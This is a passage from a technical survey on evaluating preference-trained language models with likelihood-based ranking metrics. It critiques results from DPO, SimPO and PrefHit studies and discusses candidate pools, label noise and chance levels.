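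This is why ranking accuracy differs from reward accuracy, the share of pairs in which the preferred answer has the higher implicit reward. If R3 is the preferred answer in a pair with R1, the policy's reward accuracy on that pair is 1, but its ranking accuracy is 0 whether the evaluator uses the sum or the average. Training has raised R3's likelihood relative to R1's, but not enough to make R3 the more likely answer.

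Chen and colleagues consider ranking accuracy more important in practice than reward accuracy, because users receive answers drawn from the policy, not from its ratio to another model. Reward accuracy is useful for separating what training changed from the habits the reference copy already had, including its preference for short texts. But computing it requires the reference copy, which developers don't always publish. It also provides no baseline, because every log-ratio is 0 before training.

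Length normalisation has a similar weakness. Chen and colleagues point out that there is no clear way to sample from the normalised likelihood, so a ranking based on averages doesn't describe what the policy will write. Normalisation can also favour padding. If somebody doubled R4 to 80 tokens by repeating it word for word, the second half might lower the total log-likelihood by only 4, because language models assign high probability to repeated text. The average would then rise from −1.30 to −0.70, and the worst answer in the pool would rank first. Reporting both the sum and the average, along with the typical lengths of preferred and rejected answers, at least shows the reader how much the results depend on which score is used.

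### What Chen and colleagues found in 2024

By 2024 researchers had designed several training methods, including DPO, to make preferred answers more likely than rejected ones. Chen and colleagues tested whether the resulting models ranked answers that way. They took 1,000 examples from each of six public datasets and computed likelihoods with open models (16 according to the text, but 14 in the tables). Four had gone through preference training: Llama 2 7B Chat, Tulu 2 DPO, Zephyr DPO and Gemma 7B IT. All four date from 2023 or early 2024, so their results apply to that generation of models.

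The preference labels in the six datasets came from different sources. Crowdworkers chose between two answers in Anthropic's HH-RLHF, and four people judged each pair in the Alpaca Farm validation set. GPT-4 rated the answers in UltraFeedback. The StackExchange dataset uses votes and accepted answers. Stanford Human Preferences (SHP) uses Reddit posts and counts a reply as better if it was posted later than the other but got more upvotes. Synthetic Instruct GPT-J Pairwise is machine-generated.

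The main finding was that most of the preference-tuned models had a ranking accuracy below 60%. The table compares each model with its predecessor on the test splits of two datasets.

| Before → after preference training | HH-RLHF, average | HH-RLHF, sum | SHP, average | SHP, sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B → Chat | 52.1 → 52.0 | 46.3 → 46.2 | 44.9 → 43.9 | 23.8 → 23.1 |
| Tulu 2 7B → DPO | 51.8 → 51.4 | 46.7 → 46.1 | 44.4 → 45.3 | 23.4 → 23.4 |
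| Zephyr 7B SFT → DPO | 49.5 → 50.9 | 46.2 → 46.5 | 43.9 → 42.5 | 23.5 → 23.4 |
| Gemma 7B → IT | 51.9 → 52.5 | 46.5 → 46.7 | 43.0 → 44.1 | 24.2 → 24.2 |

No score moved by more than 1.4 points, which is more striking than the 60% line. The strangest results are in the column of sums for SHP, where all 14 models scored between 23% and 25%, including GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019. Such similar scores from such different models probably reflect the data rather than the models. The most likely explanation is reply length. A rule that always picks the shorter reply would presumably also score about 24% here, and one that always picks the longer reply about 76%, higher than any model in the study.

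The 60% figure covers different metrics. For UltraFeedback and StackExchange, the metric is exact match. A random ordering of UltraFeedback's four answers is correct 1 time in 24, or 4.2% of the time, so 60% is not a reasonable expectation there. Even so, the four tuned models scored below chance, at 1.2% to 3.5%.

Synthetic Instruct is the clear exception to the low scores. By the average, three of the four tuned models scored above 94% on it, while Gemma IT scored 57%. But Llama 2 7B scored 93.6% before its chat training and 94.5% after it, so we can learn as little about preference training from these high scores as from the low ones elsewhere.

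### How accurate a perfectly trained policy would be

A low score might mean that training failed, or that the objective never asked for a high one. To separate the two, Chen and colleagues worked out what DPO or reinforcement learning from human feedback would produce if optimisation were perfect. Let $\alpha$ be the share of people who prefer $y_w$ to $y_l$. If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the ideal policy $\pi^*$ satisfies

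$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} + \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}.$$

The ideal policy starts from the reference copy's log-likelihoods and adds a bonus for the answer people prefer. It ranks the answers correctly only if the bonus exceeds any lead the reference copy gives to the wrong answer. With $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting, agreement among three raters out of four adds 11 units of log-likelihood. For unanimous votes, the researchers replaced $\alpha = 1$ with about 0.999 to keep the formula finite, which gives a bonus of 69. In the five-candidate example, the reference copy's summed log-likelihood for R4, the worst answer, is 139 higher than for R3, the best, so even perfect training on unanimous votes would leave R4 ahead on that measure.

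The idealised ranking accuracy is the share of pairs for which the bonus is large enough. Chen and colleagues computed it on Alpaca Farm, where they had each rater's vote, for values of $\beta$ from 0.01 to 10. They compared the actual accuracies with the median over these values:

| Score | Actual, four tuned models | Idealised, median over β |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 53–54% | 73–98% |
| Sum | 40–42% | 93–99% |

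They call the difference, which ranges from 19 to 59 points, the alignment gap.

A gap is believable, but its size is doubtful. At $\beta = 10$, even a unanimous vote raises the preferred answer's log-probability relative to the other's by only 0.69. Yet the lowest idealised accuracy using summed log-probabilities, which must belong to that setting, is 90% or 91% for three of the models, whose predecessors ranked only about 42% of the pairs correctly. Nearly half of all pairs would therefore have to be wrong by less than 0.69, and whole answers rarely come that close, since a single ordinary token lowers the log-probability by more than that in the example. The figures for the average have a further problem, because the researchers applied the formula to per-token averages, and its derivation holds only for probabilities of whole answers.

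### Why DPO leaves wrong orders in place

The study's explanation of the low scores doesn't depend on those figures. For one pair, let $c$ be the lead that the reference copy gives to the rejected answer, $c = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)$. Let $m$ be the lead that the policy in training gives to the chosen answer, also in log-likelihood. The quantity DPO minimises is then

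$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(m + c)\big).$$

Training starts with the policy equal to the reference copy, so $m = -c$ and the loss is 0.693 for every pair. The policy ranks the pair correctly once $m$ reaches 0, when the loss has fallen to $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$. With $\beta = 0.1$, this is 0.31 for $c = 10$ and 0.007 for $c = 50$.

In the example, with R3 chosen and R4 rejected, $c$ is 139 and the threshold is about 0.0000009. Training has already cut the loss on this pair from 0.693 to 0.287, and the implicit reward ranks R3 above R4, but R4's sum is still 128 higher. DPO's gradient on a pair also shrinks as the loss falls, so it is almost zero long before the order of the sums could change.

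Chen and colleagues looked for this pattern by training GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on HH-RLHF, three times each, and following 1,000 training pairs. In the Pythia run they describe in detail, the loss fell steadily, but when validation loss was lowest, the policy had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs the reference copy had ranked wrongly. Accuracy improved substantially only long after that, when the model was already overfitting. The hardest pairs to correct were also much longer than the easy ones, which fits the formula because summed log-likelihoods of long answers can differ by more.

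The same argument covers some relatives of DPO. Identity preference optimization (IPO) trains the policy to favour the chosen answer by a fixed margin more than the reference copy does. If the copy favours the rejected answer by more than that margin, the policy still ranks the two answers wrongly at zero loss. Haldar and colleagues prove a similar condition for whole rankings. In their method, the ideal policy keeps the reference ranking if $\beta$ is small enough to overcome the reference copy's leads. Their proof concerns the likelihood of whole answers, but their experiments score candidates by average likelihood per token.

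The evidence for the mechanism is good but comes from only one dataset. Chen and colleagues recommend using ranking accuracy only to study training, not to measure quality. In the same experiments, ranking accuracy tracked the win rate only while the policy stayed close to its reference model.

### HEAL: longer lists and the strength of preferences

Huo and colleagues extended the test from pairs to longer lists. Their benchmark, UniHypoBench, has 2,985 prompts with more than eight answers each, sampled from models as different as GPT-4o and ChatGLM3-6B. The reference ranking comes from the scores of a reward model, ArmoRM. They measure how well the policy's ranking agrees with it as (τ + 1)/2.

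They also measure how well the policy reflects the size of preferences. This measure, which they call preference strength correlation, is the Pearson correlation between the policy's likelihoods and the reward model's scores for each prompt. If a reward model gave R3, R1, R5, R2 and R4 the scores 4, 3.5, 3, 0.5 and −1, the correlation would be 0.94 with average log-likelihoods and −0.85 with summed log-likelihoods. Without logarithms, a single candidate would determine the result, because the raw probability of R4 is about a million times that of R2.

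A correlation of 1 is not quite the right target either, because a perfectly trained DPO policy would usually fall short of it. Under the ideal policy, an answer's log-likelihood is its reward divided by $\beta$ plus its log-likelihood under the reference model, up to a constant for each prompt.

The most informative results are for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and three versions of it with further preference training. The table gives their ranking accuracy on UniHypoBench in percent, first against ArmoRM and then against GRM, another reward model with different preferences.

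| Model | ArmoRM, sum | ArmoRM, average | GRM, sum | GRM, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | 54.2 | 49.8 | 51.7 | 52.7 |
| + DPO | 54.2 | 47.7 | 51.3 | 51.8 |
| + ORPO | 52.7 | 48.4 | 51.6 | 52.4 |
| + SimPO | 63.6 | 73.3 | 49.5 | 50.7 |

DPO barely changed the score on this benchmark, while SimPO gained 23.5 points when candidates were scored by average log-likelihood, roughly as the analysis by Chen and colleagues would predict. SimPO has no reference model to constrain it, and it directly optimises the length-normalised likelihood that the metric measures. The lack of a reference model isn't enough to explain the gain, because ORPO doesn't use one either and gained nothing. On held-out UltraFeedback prompts, which are closer to the training data, all three methods improved by at least 10 points when scored by summed log-likelihood.

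SimPO's gain also appears with only one reward model, ArmoRM, which supplied both the training preferences and the reference ranking. Against GRM, the SimPO model did slightly worse than the model it started from. On the human ratings in HelpSteer2, SimPO scored 44.8% for helpfulness, below the Instruct model's 46.6%. Huo and colleagues conclude that reward models can stand in for people when labels are expensive, but these numbers give little support for that. The comparison is also shaky because the paper gives the Instruct model's score against ArmoRM on HelpSteer2 as 66.8% in one place and about 47% or 51% in another, without explaining the difference.

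Another experiment replaced the other models' answers with ones sampled from the Llama models. Measured by the average, SimPO's advantage over the starting model shrank from 23.5 points to 5.6. Answers of similar style and quality are harder to tell apart, but they are the ones a policy selects among when generating text.

### The preference margin

Ranking accuracy counts a pair as right or wrong however large the lead. Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, report the lead itself, which they call the preference margin:

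$$\text{Margin} = \log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x).$$

MixDPO is a variant of DPO that allows preferences to differ in strength. Imai and colleagues wanted a measure that needs no sampling and no judge, to see whether training served some groups of annotators better than others. For a Llama model trained with ordinary DPO, the education groups with few annotators tended to have lower margins than average. These groups contribute few comparisons and so have little effect on the overall mean, which is why the researchers also report the mean of the group means. The same precaution would work for ranking accuracy. With 425 test examples per dataset, however, the smallest groups must contain very few comparisons, so their means are uncertain.

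The margin has no natural scale, and a few long answers can dominate it. If nine pairs have a margin of +2 and the tenth, R3 against R4, has a margin of −128 when summed over tokens, the mean is −11 even though the ranking accuracy is 90%. Averaging per token would turn that −128 into +0.40. It's unclear from the definition in the paper's main text whether the researchers summed or averaged, so the paper's margins are hard to compare with anyone else's. A margin can also grow while both answers become less likely, as long as the rejected answer's likelihood falls faster, and several researchers have observed this with DPO.

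### Benchmarks for reward models

Some benchmarks use the same formulas to test reward models. RewardBench gives a reward model two answers to a prompt and counts how often the preferred one gets the higher score. Similar tests count how often the best answer in a larger pool gets the highest score. Here $s(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for an answer it didn't generate. High accuracy is evidence that the reward model judges answers well, but not evidence about the answers that any policy would write.

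This distinction is easy to miss with DPO, because such a benchmark can use a DPO-trained policy as a scorer, through its implicit reward. The policy in the five-candidate example would then get full marks for picking R3, although it is more likely to write any of the other four. Huo and colleagues report both kinds of result for the four Llama-3-8B models. Accuracy on RewardBench ranges from 72.2% to 72.7%, while ranking accuracy on UniHypoBench, using the sum, ranges from 52.7% to 63.6%.

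## Choosing the candidates and their reference ranking

A preference metric can only be as good as its candidate pool and reference ranking. Building them means deciding where the candidates come from, how many to collect for each prompt, who ranks them, and how to handle ties and near-ties. Yang and colleagues collected answers from Stack Exchange, while Haldar and colleagues generated theirs with language models. In both cases these choices affected the published scores.

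### Where the candidates come from

Forum answers are free to collect, were written to solve real problems, and come with votes. Yang and colleagues built their dataset, StaCoCoQA, from 24.1 million Stack Exchange entries. They kept the 12.3 million with an answer the asker had accepted, then narrowed these to the 10 million whose question includes code. For the training and test sets, they also filtered by date, length, votes and number of answers.

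The main drawback is that language models often train on the same public posts, so a policy may give a popular answer a high likelihood because it has memorised that answer. If so, the policy should score noticeably better on questions posted before its training data ends than on later ones.

Generating the candidates avoids this problem, gives every prompt the same number of answers, and lets the evaluator control how much the answers differ in quality. Haldar and colleagues took 4,000 prompts from UltraFeedback and had each of five model configurations answer every prompt once. The reference ranking orders the answers by their scores from a Skywork reward model. The table covers the 3,854 prompts with five complete answers. Temperature controls how random the sampling is.

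| Generator | Temperature | Mean reward | Mean rank | Best of five | Worst of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.25 | 18.67 | 2.31 | 31.76% | 2.83% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.70 | 17.58 | 2.55 | 22.08% | 3.30% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.70 | 17.32 | 2.68 | 28.23% | 8.85% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.00 | 16.74 | 2.82 | 16.19% | 5.27% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.80 | 4.02 | 4.64 | 1.74% | 79.76% |

Four of the generators are close together and the smallest is far behind, so a policy can do well on some metrics just by ranking the one bad answer last. If it always does this and orders the other four at random, the squared rank differences add up to 10 on average, which gives an average Spearman's ρ of 1 − 60/120 = 0.5. Its top-1 accuracy is only 25%. A policy that always ranks the best candidate first and orders the rest at random has the same average ρ, but its top-1 accuracy is 100%.

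| Policy | Spearman's ρ | Pairwise accuracy | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst candidate last, others at random | 0.50 | 70% | 25% |
| Best candidate first, others at random | 0.50 | 70% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B before preference training | 0.439 | 67.9% | 29.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B after training with f-RPO | 0.486 | 70.0% | 28.4% |

The last two rows are results from Haldar and colleagues on their 369 test prompts. f-RPO is the training method they propose, shown here in the version with the highest ρ. Both rows look much more like a policy that identifies the worst answer than one that identifies the best. If the worst candidate's average position is $q$ and the rest of the order is random, the expected ρ is $(q-3)/4$. A policy that ordered the other candidates at random could therefore reach 0.439 by putting the worst candidate at an average position of 4.76. Training raised ρ by 0.047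 and slightly lowered top-1 accuracy, as we would expect if the policy had mostly become better at rejecting the worst answer.

Averages can't prove that the weakest generator is responsible for most of ρ, but the evaluator can check by removing that generator's answers and recomputing every metric on the remaining four. If ρ falls close to zero, the claim is correct.

The sampling temperature may give the policy another cue. The strongest generator had the lowest temperature in the pool, and at a low temperature a model mostly picks its most probable tokens. A policy that gives predictable text a high likelihood may therefore rank that generator's answers near the top, even if it has not learned what people prefer.

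Four of the five configurations are Qwen2.5 models, as are several of the policies under evaluation. Before preference training, Qwen2.5-1.5B had a ρ of −0.04, possibly because the worst answer usually came from its instruction-tuned version, whose text it can probably predict easily. The researchers didn't test this explanation or the possible effect of sampling temperature. Sampling every candidate at the same temperature, from model families that aren't under evaluation, would rule out both.

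The most realistic candidates are the policy's own samples, like those Huo and colleagues took from the Llama models. But then each new policy needs a new ranking, which is the work the metric is supposed to avoid. A reasonable compromise is to sample from several models about as strong as those under evaluation and rank the answers once.

### What a sampled pool can hide

A pool of five is a tiny sample of the answers a model could write. Researchers have studied a similar shortcut in recommender systems, where evaluators often save computation by ranking the item a user chose against a small random sample of other items instead of the whole catalogue. The evaluation that *A Systematic Review and Replicability Study of BERT4Rec for Sequential Recommendation* (2022) set out to reproduce sampled 100 other items, so the system ranked 101.

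Krichene and Rendle, in *On Sampled Metrics for Item Recommendation (Extended Abstract)*, found that this shortcut can change which of two systems looks better. Averaging over many random samples doesn't solve the problem, because even the expected scores can put the systems in the wrong order.

Suppose a catalogue has 10,000 items. System A ranks the chosen item 1st for 10% of users and 5,000th for everyone else, while system B ranks it 500th for every user. Over the full catalogue, hit@10 is 10% for A and 0% for B. If the evaluator instead ranks the chosen item against 100 random others, about five of them outrank an item in 500th place, so it usually lands near 6th and B's hit@10 rises to about 97%. About 50 of them outrank an item in 5,000th place, so A's hit@10 stays at 10%. B now scores far higher than A, although it never places the chosen item among its top ten suggestions from the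 full catalogue.

Rendle (2019) pointed out in *Evaluation Metrics for Item Recommendation under Sampling* that small samples also make different metrics behave alike. With only one sampled item, hit@1 is the probability that the chosen item outranks a random one, so it contains almost no information about the top of the list, which hit rate is supposed to measure.

Krichene and Rendle propose corrections for cases where sampling is unavoidable, but recommend not sampling at all. *Towards Reliable Item Sampling for Recommendation Evaluation* (2022) derives a better correction and points out a limit on precision. With 100 samples from 10,000 items, an evaluator can estimate an item's position only to within about 1% of the catalogue, or 100 places.

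Recommender researchers can avoid these problems by ranking the full catalogue, but nobody can list every possible answer to a prompt. The corrections don't apply either, because they assume a random sample from a known catalogue, and five answers from five chosen models are not such a sample. A preference metric therefore measures performance on only one kind of pool. Like system B, a policy may do well on an easy pool by avoiding bad answers yet be unable to tell a good answer from an excellent one. Scoring the same models on a second pool of stronger candidates shows whether the order of the models changes.

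### How many candidates

On forums, the number of answers to a question limits the size of the pool. In the most recent four years of Stack Exchange data, Yang and colleagues count 178,264 questions with three answers, 18,050 with five and only 1,304 with ten. Requiring ten answers therefore leaves a small and unusual set of questions.

Scores from pools of different sizes aren't comparable, because picking the best candidate by luck is easier in a small pool. SeAdpra's results on eight Stack Exchange topics show a clear pattern:

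| Answers per question | PrefHit@1 |
|---|---|
| 3 | Politics 42.2%, Chemistry 38.7% |
| 4 | Music 37.0%, Academia 36.4% |
| 5 | Cooking 38.5% |
| 6 | Math 32.0%, Security 25.2% |
| 7 | Code 27.0% |

The model scores much higher on political questions than on programming questions, probably in large part because the candidate pools differ in size. It may also answer political questions somewhat better. The researchers also report a mean over the eight topics, which is hard to interpret for the same reason. Using the same number of candidates for every prompt avoids the problem.

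Larger pools also take more work to rank, and the additional labels may be unreliable. In *Beyond Pairwise*, Tang and Feng (2025) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five answers per prompt, also ranked by a Skywork reward model, and varied how many of the top positions the training method used. The win rate against GPT-4 Turbo's answers was 51.2% with one position, 53.0% with two, 52.6% with three and 51.1% with four. Tang and Feng suggest that the lower candidates are harder to rank, so using more of the ranking adds noise.

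The differences are about the size of the standard error, 1.7 points, and the experiment tested training rather than evaluation. Still, the explanation is plausible, and it affects how to spend the labelling budget. Top-1 accuracy and hit@1 need only the best candidate in each pool. In a pool of five, an annotator can find it with four knockout comparisons, while comparing every pair takes ten. With a fixed budget, it is probably better to identify the best answer reliably for more prompts than to rank every candidate for fewer.

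### Who ranks them

Votes are the easiest way to get rankings, but they partly depend on when an answer was posted. In one StaCoCoQA entry, someone asks how to remove the title from an Android toolbar. The accepted answer, a single line of code posted three days after the question, has 628 votes. Another answer containing the same line, posted five months after the question, has 25. A third answer, posted in 2016 by someone who wrote that the most popular one didn't solve their problem, has 21.

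A forum's net score also doesn't show how many people voted. *CommunityBench*, which builds its pools from Reddit comments, gives the example of two comments with a net score of 5, one with 10 votes for and 5 against and the other with 100 for and 95 against. The researchers estimate the votes for and against from the net score and the share of upvotes on the whole post. They also reject near-duplicate comments. This would be sensible for PrefHit too, because a model that wrote the toolbar code could match either of the two answers that contain it and get a hit or a miss almost at random.

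Yang and colleagues wanted a better ranking than raw votes for their test set, so they wrote one set of labelling rules for both people and models. The labeller sees five answers, each with its votes and date, and ranks the one most relevant to the question first. If two are equally relevant, the more popular one goes first. Answers with outdated code should rank much lower, and neither length nor the order of presentation should matter. These rules would correct for many old answers with high vote counts, but not for the toolbar question. The two answers with the same code are equally relevant, so the one with 628 votes still ranks higher.

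Because this labelling was expensive, the test set has only 276 questions. The researchers chose recent, popular questions with short texts, so the scores may not apply to long or obscure ones. Using PrefHit saved them the cost of judging, but part of that cost moved to labelling. At $20 an hour and an assumed ten minutes per pool, ranking all 276 pools would take 46 hours and cost $920. Judging two models side by side on the same questions, at three minutes per question, would cost $276, so labelling becomes cheaper than judging by the fourth pair of models.

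With model labels, cost is no longer a reason to stop at 276 pools. Claude Opus 5.5 would rank all 276 for about $5 at late-2026 prices, assuming 3,000 input tokens and 300 output tokens per pool. Money for human labeling is better spent on having people check a random sample of the model's rankings.

A reward model costs even less. Haldar and colleagues used one to score 19,270 answers one at a time, so an answer's position in a list can't affect its score. However, the same reward model supplied the rankings for both training and testing. This helped all of their training methods, so it doesn't obviously favour one over another. But an improvement over the untrained model may only mean that the policy has learned to favour what this reward model scores highly, as happened with SimPO and ArmoRM. Reranking the test pools with a different reward model, or with people, would show how much of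 the improvement remains.

### When the labels follow the training recipe

A less obvious problem with the comparison is that SeAdpra orders its training answers by relevance, votes and age, the same three things that people and models are told to weigh when they label the test set. SeAdpra therefore learns to imitate the answers that the labellers are likely to favour. A rival method trained on a different order, such as raw votes, learns slightly different preferences and loses points on the test even if it learns them equally well.

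Suppose policy A trains on the answers the recipe ranks first, and policy B trains on the answers people would choose if they tried the code. The two targets are the same in 70% of pools. On each question, a policy's answer has a 40% chance of being closest to its own target and a 15% chance of being closest to each of the other four candidates.

| Labels in the test set | PrefHit@1, policy A | PrefHit@1, policy B |
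|---|---|---|
| From the recipe | 40% | 32.5% |
| From people who tried the code | 32.5% | 40% |

B's score in the first row is 0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 15%. Neither policy learns better than the other, but the choice of labels gives one a 7.5-point lead. SeAdpra's actual lead over RRHF was 10 questions out of 276, or 3.6 points, so a labeling effect half as large could account for all of it.

The same problem affects Yang and colleagues' conclusions from removing parts of their method. Without the popularity part, PrefHit fell from 34.8% to 29.4%, or by about 15 questions, the largest drop of any variant. They infer that popularity is extremely important in programming communities. But the labellers had instructions to consider popularity, so we should expect a model trained without it to agree with them less. The result would be much stronger if the labellers hadn't seen the votes.

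The recipe multiplies relevance and popularity, while the labelling rules put relevance first and use popularity mainly to break ties. Labellers also read the answers and may notice errors that neither votes nor embeddings capture. In the one example the researchers work through, the answer with the highest recipe score was also the one labelled best, but it beat the runner-up by only 0.038 to 0.037.

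An evaluator can easily measure the overlap by applying the training recipe to the test pools and counting how often the answer it ranks first is the labelled best answer. If the two matched 95% of the time, PrefHit would mostly measure how well a policy has learned the recipe, but the concern would be much smaller at 50%.

Labels from people who can't see votes or dates would not remove the other overlap, because the training recipe and the metric would both still use LLM2Vec.

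### Ties and close calls

Haldar and colleagues found at least one exact tie in 444 of their 3,854 pools (11.5%). They attribute this to bfloat16, a number format that saves memory by storing fewer digits. Between 16 and 32, where many of their rewards fall, it can represent only multiples of 1/8, so two answers with true rewards of 17.52 and 17.48 would both get 17.5. Computing the final score in a more precise format would avoid some of these ties, but it wouldn't make such a small difference meaningful.

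The researchers instead filtered the pools by margin, keeping a prompt only if every answer's reward was at least 0.5 higher than the next reward down. This left 2,279 prompts. Besides the 444 with ties, they discarded 1,131 where at least one gap was too small.

Filtering makes the labels more reliable, since a small gap may only reflect error in the reward model. But a margin of 0.5 is still modest. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, it corresponds to people preferring the higher-scored answer about 62% of the time, and reaching 88% would require a gap of 2. Most gaps in the filtered set are presumably larger than 0.5, but the researchers call all of these rankings "high-confidence", which is too strong a term for the closest ones.

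The filter also changes the mix of prompts in the test. FLAN, a collection of standard language tasks, made up 30% of the original sample but only 23% of the filtered set. Many FLAN tasks have a short correct answer, so several generators probably gave the same one. Removing these prompts makes sense for ranking, but the metric then covers fewer tasks with a single right answer. A table of how many prompts each source loses can help reveal such a shift, and the paper gives the figures needed to make one.

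A more serious problem is that the filtered pools are easier. Users and developers often need to choose between answers of similar quality, and the filter removes those cases. It also rejects a larger share of larger pools. If each gap had the same independent chance of passing, a filter that keeps 59% of five-answer pools, which have four gaps, would keep only about 31% of ten-answer pools, which have nine. The true figure would probably be lower, because more answers in the same range of rewards leave smaller gaps.

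The evaluator often doesn't need to discard the whole pool. Suppose the rewards are 20, 15, 10, 9.8 and 2. The filter rejects this prompt because the third and fourth rewards are too close, although the best answer is clear. For top-1 accuracy, only the gap between the first and second answers matters. For pairwise accuracy, the evaluator can skip the one close pair and use the other nine. Reporting accuracy separately for small, medium and large gaps is better still, because it shows whether a model's advantage comes only from the easy pairs.

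### When annotators disagree

A score of 100% requires a policy to match every label, including those another annotator would have chosen differently. If annotators agree on the best answer only 65% of the time, no policy can reach 100% in practice. The highest achievable score depends on the definition of "agree".

If each annotator picks the group's favourite 65% of the time and the test uses one annotator's labels, a policy that always picks the favourite scores 65%. But agreement figures usually compare two annotators with each other. Let $p$ be the probability that an annotator picks the group's favourite in a pool of five, with any other choices spread evenly over the remaining four candidates. Two annotators then agree with probability

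$$p^2 + \frac{(1-p)^2}{4},$$

which is 0.65 when $p = 0.8$. In that case the highest realistic score is 80%. A policy at 72% would have much less room for improvement than it seems.

Noise also makes differences between models look smaller. With $p = 0.8$, a policy that finds the group's favourite on a share $a$ of prompts has an expected top-1 accuracy of $0.8a + 0.05(1-a)$. The second term covers cases where the policy and the annotator choose the same wrong answer. Two policies that find the favourite on 60% and 50% of prompts would score 50% and 42.5%, so a true difference of 10 points shrinks to 7.5. Taking the majority vote of three annotators raises the limit from 80% to about 90%, at three times the cost.

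Real disagreement can be this large. The pools in *CommunityBench* have four options on average, and the mean entropy of the community's preferences is 1.54, which must be in bits because four options allow at most 1.39 nats. A split of 62%, 18%, 12% and 8% has about that entropy. The preferences are estimated from upvotes, which only roughly measure what people think, but on these estimates a substantial minority often prefers something other than the favourite.

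More annotators help only if the disagreement is random error. If some programmers want a solution without extra libraries and others want the shortest code, a larger panel will identify the majority's favourite more reliably, but a policy that serves the minority well will still score badly. The evaluator can instead accept any answer with substantial support as correct, or state in the prompt which kind of solution the user wants.

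Reward models hide the problem because they always give the same answer the same score. A policy could match such labels perfectly by learning the reward model's mistakes along with its good judgements. The same can happen with human labels if the annotators share a bias, such as a preference for long answers. A policy that scores well above the limit implied by human agreement has therefore probably either learned such a bias or been trained on the test answers.

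## Telling a result from chance

A PrefHit of 0.37 is a weak result if random selection scores 0.33 and a fairly strong one if random selection scores 0.10. To interpret a score, a reader needs to know the chance level, which is the average score of random selection, and how much the score might change if the evaluator had drawn different prompts.

### What random selection scores

Suppose someone ignores the policy and picks one candidate at random from a pool of $M$. Hit@k then averages $k/M$, because $k$ of the $M$ candidates count as hits. If they pick $k$ candidates at random, recall, the fraction of the $k$ best candidates they picked, also averages $k/M$, because each of those has a $k/M$ chance of being picked.

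Recall also has a floor. Only $M-k$ candidates lie outside the $k$ best, so if $k$ is larger than that, some of the selected candidates have to be among the best:

$$\text{Recall@}k \;\ge\; \frac{\max(0,\;2k-M)}{k}.$$

For a pool of five, this gives:

| k | Chance level, hit@k and recall@k | Lowest possible recall@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
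| 5 | 1 | 1 |

If the pools differ in size, the chance level is the average of $k/M$ over the prompts, not $k$ divided by the average $M$. When half the pools have three candidates and half have ten, chance for hit@1 is 0.217, whereas dividing one by the average size of 6.5 would give 0.154.

A simple way to compare scores with different chance levels is to rescale them so that chance becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1. If $s$ is the score and $c$ the chance level, the rescaled score is $(s-c)/(1-c)$. This changes the picture for the eight Stack Exchange topics on which Yang and colleagues tested SeAdpra:

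| Topic | Answers per question | PrefHit@1 | Chance | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 | 38.5% | 20.0% | 0.23 |
| Math | 6 | 32.0% | 16.7% | 0.18 |
| Music | 4 | 37.0% | 25.0% | 0.16 |
| Academia | 4 | 36.4% | 25.0% | 0.15 |
| Code | 7 | 27.0% | 14.3% | 0.15 |
| Politics | 3 | 42.2% | 33.3% | 0.13 |
| Security | 6 | 25.2% | 16.7% | 0.10 |
| Chemistry | 3 | 38.7% | 33.3% | 0.08 |

Politics drops from first place to sixth, and chemistry drops from second place to last. The adjustment is rough because a larger pool may also contain more near-duplicates of the best answer, but it is much better than comparing the raw percentages.

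The likelihood metrics have chance levels too. A random order averages 50% on pairwise accuracy, so the finding by Chen and colleagues that most preference-tuned models stay below 60% puts those models less than 10 points above chance. Kendall's τ and Spearman's ρ average 0 for a random order. Exact match averages $1/M!$ for $M$ candidates, or 0.83% for five, so a small percentage can still be well above chance. Haldar and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B got the whole order right on 2.98% of prompts before preference training and on 5.09% after training with the reverse-KL version of f-RPO.

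With two candidates, chance for hit@1 is 0.5. The PrefHit and SaferHit scores in Yang and colleagues' safety experiment ranged from 0.522 to 0.566, only slightly above chance. Distinguishing 0.522 from 0.5 at 95% confidence takes about 2,000 prompts.

### SeAdpra's main results against chance

The 276 programming questions in the SeAdpra test set probably have five candidates each, since the labelling instructions present five. If so, random selection would score a PrefHit@1 of 0.20, or about 55 hits. The original Llama2-7B got 56. Training therefore seems to have raised the model from chance level to 101 hits with SeAdpra and 91 with RRHF.

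The PrefRecall scores in the main results table are less impressive. They fall into two groups, about 0.56 to 0.66 and about 0.80 to 0.83. With five candidates, chance is 0.60 for recall@3 and 0.80 for recall@4, so each group is close to chance for one of them. This fits the earlier evidence from whole numbers of matches that the column mixes the two cut-offs.

Comparing recall at different cut-offs can be misleading. After rescaling to account for chance, Qwen2-7B's recall@4 falls from 0.8179 to 0.09 and Llama3-8B's recall@3 falls from 0.6425 to 0.11, which puts Llama3-8B slightly ahead. This doesn't prove that Llama3-8B is better, because the two cut-offs measure different things, but Qwen2-7B's higher raw score is no longer a reason to think Qwen2-7B is better.

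This reading is an inference, and one set of figures doesn't fit it. The paper's text gives $k$ as 3, but elsewhere the paper reports SeAdpra's 0.8279 as a recall@4. The PrefHit@3 scores are stranger, ranging from 0.42 to 0.55 when chance with five candidates is 0.60. Models could score below chance if their answers tend to resemble the worse candidates, but that would be odd for models that match the best candidate more often than chance.

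Pools of eight would make those PrefHit@3 scores plausible, since chance would be 0.375. But then it would be a coincidence that the two groups of recall scores are near 0.60 and 0.80, and that the untrained Llama2-7B's hit rate is 0.203. Five candidates therefore remains the best guess, though it leaves the PrefHit@3 scores unexplained. Yang and colleagues posted the paper on 15 February 2025, and anyone citing these numbers should check whether a later version corrects them.

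### Sampling error

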